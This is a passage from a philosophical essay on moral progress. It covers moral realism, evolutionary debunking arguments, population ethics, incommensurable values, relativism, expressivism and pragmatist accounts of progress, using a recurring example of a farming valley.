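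It is unclear whether the truths in the historical cases are new or only newly visible. In *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, Setiya (2023) takes Nagel to mean that basic human rights became a moral truth only when people could make sense of them. Setiya notes that Nagel considers the alternative in a footnote, that the truth was always there and earlier people can't be blamed for missing it. Setiya does not see why the choice matters for Nagel.

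How we compare societies across centuries depends partly on whether something can become valuable over time. Suppose that in 1750 a censor read every pamphlet in the valley and nobody minded. If free expression was valuable all along, the censorship made the valley worse than it might have been. If it became valuable only later, someone ranking 1750 against 2000 has to decide whether the valley's later freedom is a gain over the earlier period or only meets a standard that had not applied before. On this second kind of realism, the truth about what is valuable still doesn't depend on whether people accept it once they can understand it, but ranking past and present is less straightforward.

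Critics want to know what makes such claims true. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be very strange, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel answered that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can view the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not a mysterious extra property. Mackie replied in discussion that we don't need such reasons to explain anything that happens, so we have no grounds to believe in them. Nagel thought this assumed what Mackie had to prove, that only things that help to explain events are real. In his later book, Nagel says that nothing makes these truths true and that they are simply true in themselves. Cottingham finds this too abrupt, and thinks that without a foundation Nagel's realism risks becoming mere assertion. Explanations have to stop somewhere, but it is awkward for realists that theirs stop at the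 claims anti-realists doubt.

### Whether evolution could have led us to the truth

Street supports those doubts with an argument about where human values come from. An animal that treated danger to its life as a reason to approach would die early and leave few descendants, while one that treated another animal's help as a reason to help in return would tend to leave more. People across cultures do think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours and shun those who harm them. Chimpanzees seem to have rougher versions of some of these tendencies.

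Street thinks that natural selection gave people basic, unreflective tendencies rather than complete moral judgements, and that these tendencies strongly influenced what people came to judge once they could talk and reflect. If human beings had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another man's offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If they had evolved like social insects, they might see their own survival as good only so far as it served the community. She says that these evolutionary claims are speculative, but that her argument needs only their outline to be right.

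Realists then have to say how the pressures of selection relate to the independent truths they believe in. If they say there is no relation, Street argues, then selection has pushed human values about as wind and tide would push a boat whose owner wanted to reach Bermuda. The boat would get there only by extraordinary luck, and by the same reasoning most human value judgements are probably false. Realists may object that people can correct their values by reflecting critically on them. Street answers that reflection always tests some value judgements against others. If all of these judgements came from a source unconnected with the truth, comparing them with one another will not reveal which are correct.

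Realists may instead say that ancestors who could recognise truths about value survived better because of it. Parfit suggested that human beings might owe their success to responding to reasons, as giraffes owe theirs to long necks. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with her own "adaptive link" account. On her account, a value judgement helps an animal by connecting a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who feel that they must feed their children leave more descendants whether or not it is true that they must. Street argues that this explanation is simpler, because it needs no independent truths, and that it is clearer and more informative about why people make these judgements and not others.

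Realists have defended both answers to the question of whether people's moral beliefs have tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking fail and that it is less implausible than most philosophers assume. Michael Huemer also thinks that people have tracked moral truth, and cites the spread of liberal values. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then selection left people with many true beliefs about value by making them pursue pleasure and avoid pain, even if the truth of those beliefs played no part in the process. If that claim about pleasure and pain is false, then people are badly mistaken about value, and a realist should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that in neither case does evolution add to the doubts about moral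 knowledge that realists already faced.

Street can fairly object that the realist is not entitled to the first supposition, since the belief that pain is bad is one of those her argument calls into question. But a standard that forbids any use of the disputed beliefs would be hard to meet on any subject. Nobody can confirm that the senses are reliable without using them, for example. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, sets out a common reply along similar lines. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and few people want to say that what the evidence supports depends on their attitudes. The comparison helps realists only partly, because true beliefs about where predators are have an obvious use in staying alive, and it is much less obvious what use true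 beliefs about ultimate value would have.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek reply that selection favoured a general ability to reason because it helped people to survive, and that this ability also lets people grasp things that never helped anyone to survive, such as astrophysics and the equal importance of strangers' pain. They would not expect selection to produce universal benevolence, so they think an evolutionary explanation does not discredit it. Street had anticipated this kind of reply in her paper, arguing that a sophisticated capacity for recognising independent values is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen as an accidental by-product. Even if Singer can answer her, he saves very little of ordinary morality. Evolution readily explains the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and by his reasoning that counts against the belief.

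Street also has an argument specifically about pain. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If pain is only the sensation, it is hard to see why a patient who didn't mind it, or even enjoyed it, would have any reason to get rid of it. If minding is part of what makes a sensation a pain, then the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude.

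The realist can accept that minding is part of the experience of pain, just as Hitler's values were part of the facts about Hitler. The realist only has to deny that the badness of the whole experience depends on whether the sufferer or anyone else believes it is bad. This requires a narrower definition of realism than Street's, since she counts even unreflective aversion as an evaluative attitude, but most defenders of objective value seem to have had the narrower one in mind. Pain therefore remains the realist's best case. Claims about honour, family loyalty or the value of an unseen landscape are much more vulnerable to Street's argument.

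### Whether anything is simply good

Even someone who accepts that pain is bad for everyone may doubt that "a better world" means anything. In 1956, Peter Geach argued that "good" always works like "small" and not like "red". A red car is simply red, but a small elephant is small only for an elephant. In the same way, a good burglar is good at burglary, not simply good. People can recognise a good knife because they know what knives are for, but nobody knows what worlds are for.

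Philippa Foot took the point further in the 1980s. She accepted that a benevolent person aims at other people's good, and that within benevolence it makes sense to call one outcome better than another, but she denied that there is an outside standard of good outcomes for deciding whether to be just or to keep a promise. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that everything good is good in some way, such as good to eat or good for Alfred. Andersson's *Jumping the Hurdles of Moral Progress* quotes her remark that someone who insists a thing is just plain good must be "a philosopher making a joke".

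Ruth Chang holds that every comparison of value needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than the other. On this view, Mozart was not simply better than Michelangelo, though he might have been more creative or worse at chess. Andersson thinks this requirement may be largely about communication, since a listener who hears only that one thing is better than another has to guess how.

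A realist can offer Nagel's idea as the covering consideration for whole worlds, so that one world is better than another with respect to what anyone has reason to want, whoever they are. This removes the oddity that Geach and Thomson found in plain goodness, because the realist no longer relies on it. But Foot could agree that everyone has a reason to want the burn patient's pain to end, and still doubt that there are enough such reasons to rank entire worlds with all their gains, losses and injustices. Moore treated a world's goodness as something a reader could simply perceive, but a realist who defines it by reasons has to say what those reasons are, and pain accounts for only some of them.

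Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrates a related difficulty with the choice between spending all one's salary on an expensive hobby and giving some of it to charity. The hobby is better for the spender, but the gift is better, period. Comparing the options by either standard already favours one of them, and there may be no third, unbiased standard. Andersson accepts that if personal and impersonal good have no common measure, this question about progress has no answer, but he adds that this would be a problem for ethics as a whole, not just for the idea of progress.

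### Better for nobody

A cautious reply to Geach and Thomson might be that one world is better than another only if it is better for somebody. Parfit showed that this view runs into trouble whenever a choice affects the distant future. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. New technology changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have existed even if nobody had invented railways or motor cars.

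Suppose that in 1850 the people of the valley must choose whether to burn their coal quickly or slowly. The choice affects who has children with whom, so nobody alive in 2050 under one policy would have existed under the other. A third policy leads to a much larger population. All the lives are worth living, and the numbers measure how well they go.

| Policy | People in 2050 | Well-being of each | Total well-being |
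|---|---|---|---|
| Burn coal quickly | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Burn coal slowly | 1,000 others | 80 | 80,000 |
| Larger population | 5,000 others | 20 | 100,000 |

Burning the coal quickly seems to lead to a worse 2050 than burning it slowly. But the people who live at level 50 under the fast policy have no complaint on their own behalf, because they would never have lived under the slow one. The people who live at level 80 under the slow policy are also no better off than they would otherwise have been. If a future can be better only by being better for someone, the slow policy does not make 2050 better. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

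Parfit answered that it doesn't matter who the people are. He held that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. This principle ranks the slow policy above the quick one, but it doesn't apply to the larger population, because the number of people differs. The larger population ranks first by total well-being and last by average well-being. Ranking by total also implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people who flourish. He looked for a theory that would handle every case and avoid this conclusion, but admitted that he had not found one.

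John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) offers principles that explain Parfit's verdict. Replacing one person with another whose life goes equally well leaves a world equally good. If two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first while none are worse off, the first world is better. Imagine a third future in which the thousand people from the quick policy's future live at level 80, as the people in the slow policy's future do. This third future is exactly as good as the slow one by the first principle, and better than the quick one by the second, because the same people live at 80 instead of 50. So the slow future is better than the quick one, although it is better for nobody.

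Broome denied that existing can be better for a person than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom things were worse. He also examined the common view that adding someone with a decent life makes a world neither better nor worse. Suppose adding Ann at wellbeing level 50 leaves the world equally good, and so does adding her at level 60. Then the two worlds that contain Ann must be equally good. But she is better off in the second, and nobody is worse off. Broome concluded that there can be only one level at which adding a person is neutral, and he thought its exact position is vague.

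Some philosophers distrust this way of thinking about the future. Setiya objects that the best-developed models of population ethics imply that trillions of mediocre lives across the solar system would be better than billions of blissful ones on Earth, and he calls for better concepts. Adams (1989) thinks some of Parfit's paradoxes about the further future have solutions Parfit did not consider. He would base concern for later generations on a commitment to humanity's future as a shared project, which people can want to go well without adding up benefits to individuals.

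The non-identity problem makes it hard to maintain that every improvement must be an improvement for someone, but it does not show that an impersonal ranking of worlds is independent of attitudes. An anti-realist can care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, and a relativist about progress can rank worlds on that basis from within a particular moral outlook.

### Societies that nobody can rank

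Some pairs of societies seem to resist ranking even when everyone agrees about who lives in them and how. Andersson discusses the familiar claim that modernisation gives people more individual freedom but less community and solidarity. Let F be a society with a great deal of freedom and little solidarity, and S a society with the reverse. Many people would say that neither is better overall. The extra hour of leisure in the valley suggested that such societies need not be equally good either, and Chang's small-improvement argument sets this out step by step:

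1. F is not better than S, and S is not better than F.
2. F+, which is just like F except for one more public library, is slightly better than F.
3. F+ is still not better than S.
4. If F and S were equally good, anything better than F would also be better than S.
5. So F and S are not equally good.

If the premises are true, F is neither better than S, nor worse, nor equally good. One can resist this conclusion by saying that one society really is better, although nobody can tell which. Broome suggested that many such cases involve vagueness, so that it is indeterminate which society is better. Others say that F and S are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them.

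Chang thinks that F and S are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity. A version of F in which people have lost almost all their freedom and gained nothing in return is plainly worse than S, so it is comparable with S. Restoring the freedoms a little at a time, beginning with a newspaper and the right to move house, eventually turns this society back into F. Chang holds that no single small change of this kind can make a comparable pair incomparable, so F must be comparable with S too. Her reasoning resembles the old puzzle in which no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, and an argument of that form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

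Dan Egonsson worried that people who believe in incomparable values would have to give up comprehensive judgements of moral progress. Andersson disagrees, partly because mixed gains and losses are often easy to assess. When a badminton player improves, loses form through tendonitis and then recovers, people can tell at each stage whether she plays better than when she began. Assessment becomes difficult only when a value such as freedom has several dimensions and the concept doesn't determine how to combine them. To judge that there has been progress, people need to know only that a later state is better, not how much better.

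For the pairs that remain unranked, Andersson says that if F is not determinately better than S, a society that changes from S to F has not determinately made progress. This judgement about one change does not undermine the idea of progress. The two societies may well be comparable on narrower matters, such as personal freedom or the emancipation of women. People in F can still aim for a society with F's freedom and S's solidarity, which would be better than both.

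This is a convincing defence of the concept. But people choosing between technological futures will rarely find one that is better in every respect, and the true ordering may not rank the pairs they most need to compare. Andersson's advice to pick a narrower respect would help them only if they knew which one to pick. The farmer could ask about harvests and her neighbour about forests, and each could get a true answer without learning which valley is better overall.

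## The view that "better" depends on who is judging

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner rejected the kind of realism under which the farmer or her neighbour could simply be right about the hillside. In *The Problematics of Moral and Legal Theory* (1997), his Holmes Lectures at Harvard, he argued that moral philosophers have neither the arguments nor the emotional power to change what people believe, and that "moral progress" has no useful meaning and nobody can demonstrate it. In a book two years later, he allowed that people could use the phrase with great caution, because moral progress is "in the eye of the beholder".

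Posner regarded a morality as a local system of social control. A few rules may be common to all societies, such as not lying all the time, but he thought they were too abstract to decide real cases, since what counts as murder or bribery varies enormously from place to place. He thought people could assess a moral code as they would a hammer, by how well it helps a society survive or reach its other goals, but this test applies only to the code as a means to those goals.

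### Judging the past by standards the past produced

Posner thought it provincial for modern people to say that they are right about slavery and the ancient Greeks were wrong. The underlying objection is that such judgments are circular. People in the valley of 2000 judge the valley of 1750 by values that formed over the intervening 250 years, so they would probably have approved of the change in values whichever way it had gone.

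A toy model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the villagers' view on some question is a point on a line, and each generation tosses a coin to move it one step left or right. After *n* generations, the average squared distance from the starting point is *n*. Villagers looking back will therefore find that their parents were one step away, their ancestors four generations ago were typically about two steps away, and those sixteen generations ago about four. To the villagers, this history looks like a steady approach to the correct view, although only coin tosses produced it. Their descendants will drift away from them in the same way, so the future will look like decline.

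An impression of moral progress is therefore weak evidence of it, since drift would create the same impression. But some changes do not look like drift. An enslaved person in 1750 already wanted to be free, without needing the values of 2000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that Americans were arguing against slavery before the Civil War, so even a relativist can say that the country progressed by accepting what some of its own values already implied. The entry questions whether every supposed case of progress fits this pattern. Changes in how much people prize honour, or how often they visit their second cousins, may be closer to random drift.

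The American philosopher Richard Rorty accepted the charge of provincialism but denied that it mattered. In *Dewey and Posner on Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Rorty (2007) replied that all our judgements are provincial, and asked what criteria other than our own we could use. He argued that Galileo's dependence on expensive new lenses casts no doubt on the Copernican theory. Similarly, he thought, modern nations may have needed wealth and luck to give up slavery and still have become morally better by doing so. Posner objected that moralists, unlike scientists, do not reach a consensus. Rorty responded that agreement on practices is enough, even without agreement on principles. Posner himself had remarked that Antonin Scalia, a conservative Supreme Court justice, would now consider the lash and the stocks cruel. Nussbaum, a philosopher who commented on Rorty's lecture, agreed with him that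 there has been moral progress.

Rorty is right that nobody can judge without standards, so the circularity alone does not discredit a judgement. His comparison with astronomy is less convincing. An Aristotelian astronomer who wanted to predict the position of Mars could eventually see that newer theories did this better, by a test he already accepted. Abolition would give the slave, but not the slaveholder, more of what he already wanted, so the claim that it was progress depends partly on whose earlier standards we apply.

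### What a judge is doing when she says "better"

*The Jurisprudential Critique of Moral Progress* (2007), a post on a law blog, describes a sceptical view close to Posner's. On this view, "slavery is wrong" is about the tastes and sentiments of people in a society that condemns slavery, rather than about slavery itself. This is only one form of anti-realism, and anti-realists disagree about what the farmer is doing when she says a cleared valley would be better.

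According to simple subjectivism, the farmer who calls the cleared valley better is reporting her own preference. Her statement is true if she prefers it, and her neighbour's opposite statement is true if he prefers the wild valley. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a more developed view of this kind, on which "this action is right" can be true when someone who approves of the action says it, while "this action is wrong" is true when someone who disapproves says it. Simple subjectivism makes being right too easy, because the farmer could be wrong only by misreading her own feelings. Yet people often look back on values they sincerely held and decide they were mistaken.

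Relativists about groups hold that the truth of her statement depends on the standards of a society. This leaves more room for error, because a society's basic standards can imply things that its members have not noticed. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, points out that such a view can even be objective in one ordinary sense. If what a person may do depends on her society's code, and that code permits an act, then anyone who says she may not do it is mistaken. But the farmer may belong to a village, a church and a nation whose standards for forests conflict, and there is no neutral way to decide which of these groups has authority over her. The view also seems to imply that a dissident who attacks her society's most basic standards is wrong by definition, and it is hard to believe that every such dissident is wrong.

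Expressivists, including Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, think that the farmer is expressing a favourable attitude to the cleared valley, not reporting anything about herself or her society. Similarly, someone who shouts "Ouch!" expresses pain without stating that she is in pain. Gibbard at first took such judgements to express acceptance of norms. He later compared them to plans, so that to call the cleared valley better is, roughly, to plan to choose it if the choice arises. Blackburn set out to show that people who express attitudes can still properly speak of truth, error and improvement, a programme he called quasi-realism.

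Peter Geach raised a problem for expressivists. Someone can say "if the lamps made the valley better, felling the trees was worth it" without approving of the lamps, so the word "better" seems to keep its meaning where it expresses no approval. Gibbard answered that a judgement rules out some pairs, each made up of a complete description of the facts and a complete plan for what to choose given any facts. The conditional about the lamps rules out every pair on which they made the valley better but the felling was not worth it. If the speaker also accepts that the lamps made the valley better, only pairs on which the felling was worth it remain, so she can draw that conclusion as in ordinary logic. Critics object that this account identifies which attitudes clash but doesn't explain why.

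### A pill that makes everyone approve of cruelty

Anti-realists also have to choose whose attitudes count when the world they are judging contains people with different attitudes. Relativists face a version of this choice. Appraiser relativists apply the standards of the person judging, while agent relativists apply the standards of the people being judged. Calling a future society "better" could mean that it is better by the values we hold now or by the values that prevail in that society.

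Suppose a few villagers stage dogfights, and nearly everyone else hates them. A chemist offers to put a drug in the water that will make everybody, including children not yet born, approve of cruelty. The village will then hold dogfights every week to general applause. Scores out of ten might look like this:

| | By the values villagers hold now | By the values that prevail in each valley |
| --- | --- | --- |
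| No drug, occasional dogfights | 7 | 7 |
| Drug, weekly dogfights | 1 | 10 |

By prevailing values, the chemist has improved the valley. Worse, he could improve almost anything by that standard, because changing what people want is often easier than giving them what they want. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a related case, a machine that follows the rule "Do what I want" and could satisfy it by changing its owner's wants. The right-hand column is also flawed because its 7 and its 10 come from different sets of values, and nothing guarantees that the two scales match.

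Judging by the values the villagers hold now gives the expected verdict, since the villagers condemn both the extra cruelty and the drug that makes people enjoy it. But this rule protects any values. Suppose the villagers of 1750 liked watching dogs fight, and a chemist offered them a drug that would make everyone hate cruelty. Judging by the values they held then, they would refuse it for the same reason we refuse the drug that makes people enjoy cruelty. Under a rule that keeps present values fixed, a change in values can count as an improvement only if the present values already include some wish to be corrected, for instance by what people would think after careful reflection.

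Some relativists have tried to limit which values can count. David Wong holds that a true morality must promote cooperation and allow people to flourish, so a society's acceptance of a morality is not enough to make it true. David Copp similarly requires a justified moral code to meet needs that he thinks all societies share, such as maintaining the population and its system of cooperation. These limits would exclude a drug that made the villagers attack one another. They may not exclude the dogfights, since people can cooperate in being cruel to dogs.

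Blackburn's expressivism passes the test in a different way. He held that cruelty to dogs would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it, and treated this as an ordinary moral judgement. A person who makes it imagines a world in which everybody approves of the cruelty, and condemns that world too. Realists will object that the drugged villagers can say with equal conviction that kindness would be bad even if everyone approved of it. The expressivist can sincerely call the villagers mistaken, but realists will see this as only another expression of disapproval.

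### Progress without moral facts

Posner and many of his opponents agree that moral progress requires moral realism. Posner thought realism was false and concluded that people should be wary of talk of progress. Emrys Westacott sets out the opposite argument, that relativism must be false because it implies that the abolition of slavery was not progress, when it plainly was. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, thinks that both arguments oversimplify. There are positions besides realism and relativism, and he holds that both objectivists and subjectivists can make sense of moral progress in their own terms.

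He does not argue for this at length, but the reasoning is simple. A change is progress by a judge's standard whenever she ranks the world after it above the world before it. This comparison needs one ranking that covers both worlds, and a judge can have one whether or not moral facts exist. Westacott's argument works only against someone who judges the slave society by its own code and the later society by another. A relativist who applies her own code to both can call abolition progress. She cannot say that it would also be progress for a judge with the opposite ranking, and a realist may think that this omits what mattered in calling abolition progress.

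Rønnow-Rasmussen adds that not every change for the better counts as progress. When his favourite team scores, for example, things improve without necessarily progressing. Many philosophers think progress also needs some kind of purpose or direction.

Someone who hates lamps can still call a new one an advance. Rønnow-Rasmussen gives the example of builders finishing the first floor of a building, which it seemed natural to him to call progress even for someone who saw no value in the building. Such a speaker might mean that the builders are nearer to something *they* value. The speaker might instead believe that the change is valuable if the building is, which doesn't commit the speaker to valuing the building, just as "in case of emergency, press the button" doesn't tell anyone to press it now. A critic of technology could use either form to describe progress towards a fully mechanised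 valley while dreading it. Both forms rely on someone being able to call the goal good outright, so they can't replace the evaluative meaning of progress.

### Ways of life too remote to appraise

Even a judge with a complete ranking may wonder whether it is worth applying to people who lived very differently. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a limited relativism on this basis, although he scorned the usual kind. In *Interlude*, a chapter from a book first published in 1972, Williams (2013) called relativism "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". He meant the popular view that "right" only means right for a given society, and that it is therefore wrong for one society to interfere with another. The conclusion uses "wrong" in a non-relative sense, which the premise rules out.

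Williams's own view, the relativism of distance, is that whether we should appraise another outlook depends on whether we could adopt it. He called a confrontation between outlooks *real* if we could adopt the other one without losing our grip on reality, and *notional* if we could not. Nobody today could take up the life of a medieval samurai, so Williams thought appraising it had no point, though people can learn about it and find it fascinating. When we could adopt the other outlook, he thought we should appraise it, because we may have to decide whether to live by it.

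The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by saying that it would be inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust. The example is awkward because, according to *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, social justice was the one exception Williams allowed to his relativism. He also meant his relativism to cover only fairly large systems of belief, so it doesn't protect a single custom from criticism.

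It is not obvious why distance should matter. We cannot become samurai, but that seems no reason to withhold judgement on a samurai who tests his sword on a passing peasant. Williams's view is more plausible as advice about which judgements are worth making than as a claim about which ones make sense. It also fits the past better than the future. The people of 2300 may live in a way that none of us could adopt, which would make their outlook as remote from us as the samurai's. But our decisions may determine whether anyone lives that way, and someone choosing whether to build towards such a world needs to judge it even though she will never live there.

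### What two judges can both accept

People rarely disagree about everything. Suppose the farmer and her neighbour are considering four possible futures for their valley. The farmer ranks them by the size of the wheat harvest, and her neighbour ranks them by how much land stays wild.

| Future | Wheat (tons) | Wild land (acres) | Farmer's rank | Neighbour's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared: machines fell most of the forest | 100 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
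| Seed: better seed on less land | 80 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Eroded: clearing ruins the soil | 60 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Old: farming stays as it is | 40 | 50 | 4 | 2 |

The four futures make six pairs, and the judges' shared ranking includes only the pairs that both rank the same way. Both put Cleared above Eroded, Seed above Eroded, and Seed above Old. They disagree about the other three pairs, so those stay unranked. In the diagram, a line joins a better future to a worse one below it.

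```
   Cleared        Seed
         \       /    \
          \     /      \
          Eroded        Old
```

The result is a partial ordering, which is still useful. Moving from Old to Seed is progress by either judge's standard, so they can make the change without first agreeing about wheat or wolves. Both also have reason to avoid Eroded as long as Cleared or Seed is available. The ordering does not rank Cleared against Seed or establish whether clearing the old valley would be an improvement.

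Adding judges can remove rankings from the shared ordering but never add any. If a third villager ranks the futures in the reverse of the farmer's order, all three shared rankings disappear. If *n* judges ranked the futures at random, the chance that they would all agree about a given pair would be 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is one half for two judges and one in 512 for ten. Large groups share rankings only when their values overlap. An ordering that had to satisfy every possible judge, including people who had drunk the chemist's drug, would probably be empty. Someone therefore has to make a value judgement about whose rankings to include.

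The shared ordering also falls short of what realists want, because it would change if both neighbours changed their minds, even though it doesn't depend on which of them is speaking. It still weakens Posner's conclusion, because a judgment that depends on people's values can be shared by everyone who has to live with the result.

### When generations disagree

Suppose a mill owner says in 1850 that the factory has made the valley better, and his great-great-granddaughter says in 2000 that it made the valley worse. If he means "better by the standards of 1850" and she means "worse by the standards of 2000", both may be right, and they don't actually disagree. Relativists often begin from the depth of moral disagreement, so it is awkward for them if their theory implies that people like these two don't disagree.

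A critic put the same objection to Yudkowsky about abortion. If Bob only means that his own norms prohibit it, Sally can agree that they do and still think abortion permissible. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky replied that Bob has no direct and infallible access to what his own morality implies, so there is something to dispute. This reply works for people whose deepest standards coincide, since each may help the other see what those standards require. But the mill owner and his descendant might find, after every correction, that he cares more about output and she cares more about the people at the looms. Some relativists instead change the account of truth. On their view, the owner and his descendant make opposite claims about the same thing, but whether a claim is true depends on the standards of whoever assesses it.

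Expressivists say that people can disagree without either of them describing anything falsely. Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher writing in the 1940s, called this disagreement in attitude. Two sisters may agree on every fact about the family house and about each other's wishes, but if one wants to sell it and the other wants to keep it, they still disagree, because they cannot both have their way. The farmer and her neighbour disagree in this sense about the hillside. People who plan an irreversible technology also disagree in this sense with the grandchildren who will wish they had not built it, although the planners may die before the grandchildren can object.

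This explanation applies less obviously to the mill owner, because nobody in 2000 can decide what he builds. Gibbard's account covers such cases by letting people plan for situations they will never be in. Someone can plan what to do if she were Caesar at the Rubicon, and the mill owner's descendant can plan not to build if she were in his place, with his knowledge and opportunities. Her plan conflicts with his even though she can never carry it out.

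Philosophers dispute whether expressivism escapes relativism. Blackburn thinks it does, because the descendant who says that the mill owner was wrong is condemning what he did, not saying that his claim was true for him. Philippa Foot and Russ Shafer-Landau have argued that expressivists are still committed to a form of relativism. Expressivism explains how the two generations can disagree, but it doesn't give them a method for settling the disagreement. If both plans are coherent and neither rests on a factual mistake, the expressivist can choose between them only by appealing to further attitudes.

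## The view that progress is what solves problems or survives reflection

The mill owner and his great-great-granddaughter could correct all their factual mistakes and still disagree about the factory. But some philosophers think people can judge whether the valley progressed without relying on facts about value that don't depend on anyone. Pragmatists ask what problems the villagers had and whether a change solved them. Others ask what the villagers would value if they knew more and thought harder.

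### Progress from a problem

In *Naturalising Kant*, Kitcher (2022) complains that theories about the nature of moral truth give a reformer no guidance. He proposes that moral progress consists in identifying problems and overcoming them, usually only in part. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), he describes this as "progress from rather than progress to". A doctor can similarly bring down a fever without a picture of perfect health. Niiniluoto's pianist also had no endpoint in mind, but she needed a standard of good playing, whereas Kitcher's reformer starts from what is going wrong now.

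Kitcher thinks morality began between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, in bands of 30 to 70 people. Members could recognise one another's wishes and adjust to them, but not well enough to live together easily, so they made rules. He believes everyone in the band discussed these rules, until shamans and prophets claimed access to the divine and came to dominate. This history is partly guesswork, since Palaeolithic discussions left no records. Even if morality began as a way of keeping the peace, people might now have good reason to want something else from it.

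Kitcher's method does not depend on the history. When people complain about an existing moral rule, the community ranks the complaints and starts with those whose remedy would bring the most relief. It then asks whether each complaint is warranted and, if so, looks for a remedy. Ideally, people settle this in a conversation that includes every perspective among those affected. They use well-supported information, do not appeal to disputed dogma, try to understand one another's points of view, and look for an outcome that everyone can tolerate. Kitcher uses this ideal to diagnose what is wrong with actual debates.

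The philosopher William James wrote that "the cries of the wounded" would save moral philosophers from error. Kitcher finds this too optimistic, because other people often ignore the cries, and sometimes the wounded do not cry. Some slaves accepted their inferior status, and some gay people regretted their own "depraved tendencies". Kitcher therefore wants a permanent inquiry into which kinds of life people consider suitable for whom, with willing participants experimenting where discussion can't settle the matter.

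The Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice, describing Kitcher's Munich lectures, noted that such an account has to explain how a situation can be a problem when hardly anyone sees one, and how a whole community can wrongly agree that it has one. Kitcher's answer depends on what people would conclude in an ideal conversation. Villagers who blame a failed harvest on a witch would clear her if they were better informed. If the village's servants never complain because they have learned to think they deserve no better, a conversation that examined this belief might reveal a problem nobody had mentioned.

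### Protest and learning

Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, quotes a commentator who thinks that much moral progress happened because the oppressed eventually seized some power. The suffragists, for example, were not invited to a conversation. Kellogg finds neither conversation nor power a sufficient explanation, because neither explains how people change preferences that had seemed fixed. He thinks conflict can change such preferences by changing how people define the problem. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who built a device for assisted death that only the patient could activate. A court convicted Kevorkian of homicide in 1999, but his case opened the debate to more than the choice between calling such a death suicide and calling it murder.

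The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives protest a larger role than Kitcher does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she traces much moral blindness to unaccountable power, which lets people keep their biases, and thinks better arguments rarely correct it. Social movements, and sometimes violent resistance, can unsettle a norm enough to make people reflect on it instead of rationalising it. The slave trader John Newton, though deeply religious, had no scruples about his trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

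Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, argues that we can tell whether a change of norms is progress, without assuming that our own norms are right, by evaluating the process that produced the change. If people reduced their biases or tested new norms in "experiments in living", we have some reason to think the outcome is an improvement. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, applies this approach to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all experimented with systems of free labour after slavery. The freed people contested the terms of their work and so helped to determine what freedom would mean.

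This partly answers the worry about random drift, since a change people reached by hearing from those they had ignored differs from one a coin toss could have produced. But protest does not always correct bias, as opponents of equal rights have also marched and rioted. Anderson can distinguish them from the abolitionists by pointing out that abolition brought excluded people into the argument, but this reply works only if inclusion is a mark of a good process.

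Jaeggi treats progress as a kind of learning and regression as a blockage of it. Someone who woke up able to fly would not have made progress in flying, because she would have learned nothing. Jaeggi distinguishes first-order problems from second-order ones. When drought ruins an agrarian society's harvest, the shortage of food is a first-order problem. If droughts keep coming and the society still builds no grain stores, its inability to respond is a second-order problem. A society progresses when it can change the institutions and beliefs that prevent it from responding, and it regresses when it shuts out the experience that would show it what to change.

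Jaeggi also reverses the usual order of explanation, holding that people come to understand what is good by understanding progress and do not need a prior account of the good to recognise progress. This is hard to accept without qualification. A secret police force might study its failures, reform its training and become very good at learning how to catch dissidents. Jaeggi could call this regression, because the force silences people whose experience ought to inform the society's learning. But she would then be judging learning partly by its openness to other people's experience, and that standard already has a good deal of ethical content.

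### The refrigerator problem

Kitcher's examples concern moral practices, but in a lecture at the American Academy in Berlin he extended his account to social progress in general. He said problems arise when the physical, social or cultural environment changes and undermines institutions that used to work. New technology often causes such changes. The history of refrigerants is a good test of his account because each solution created another problem.

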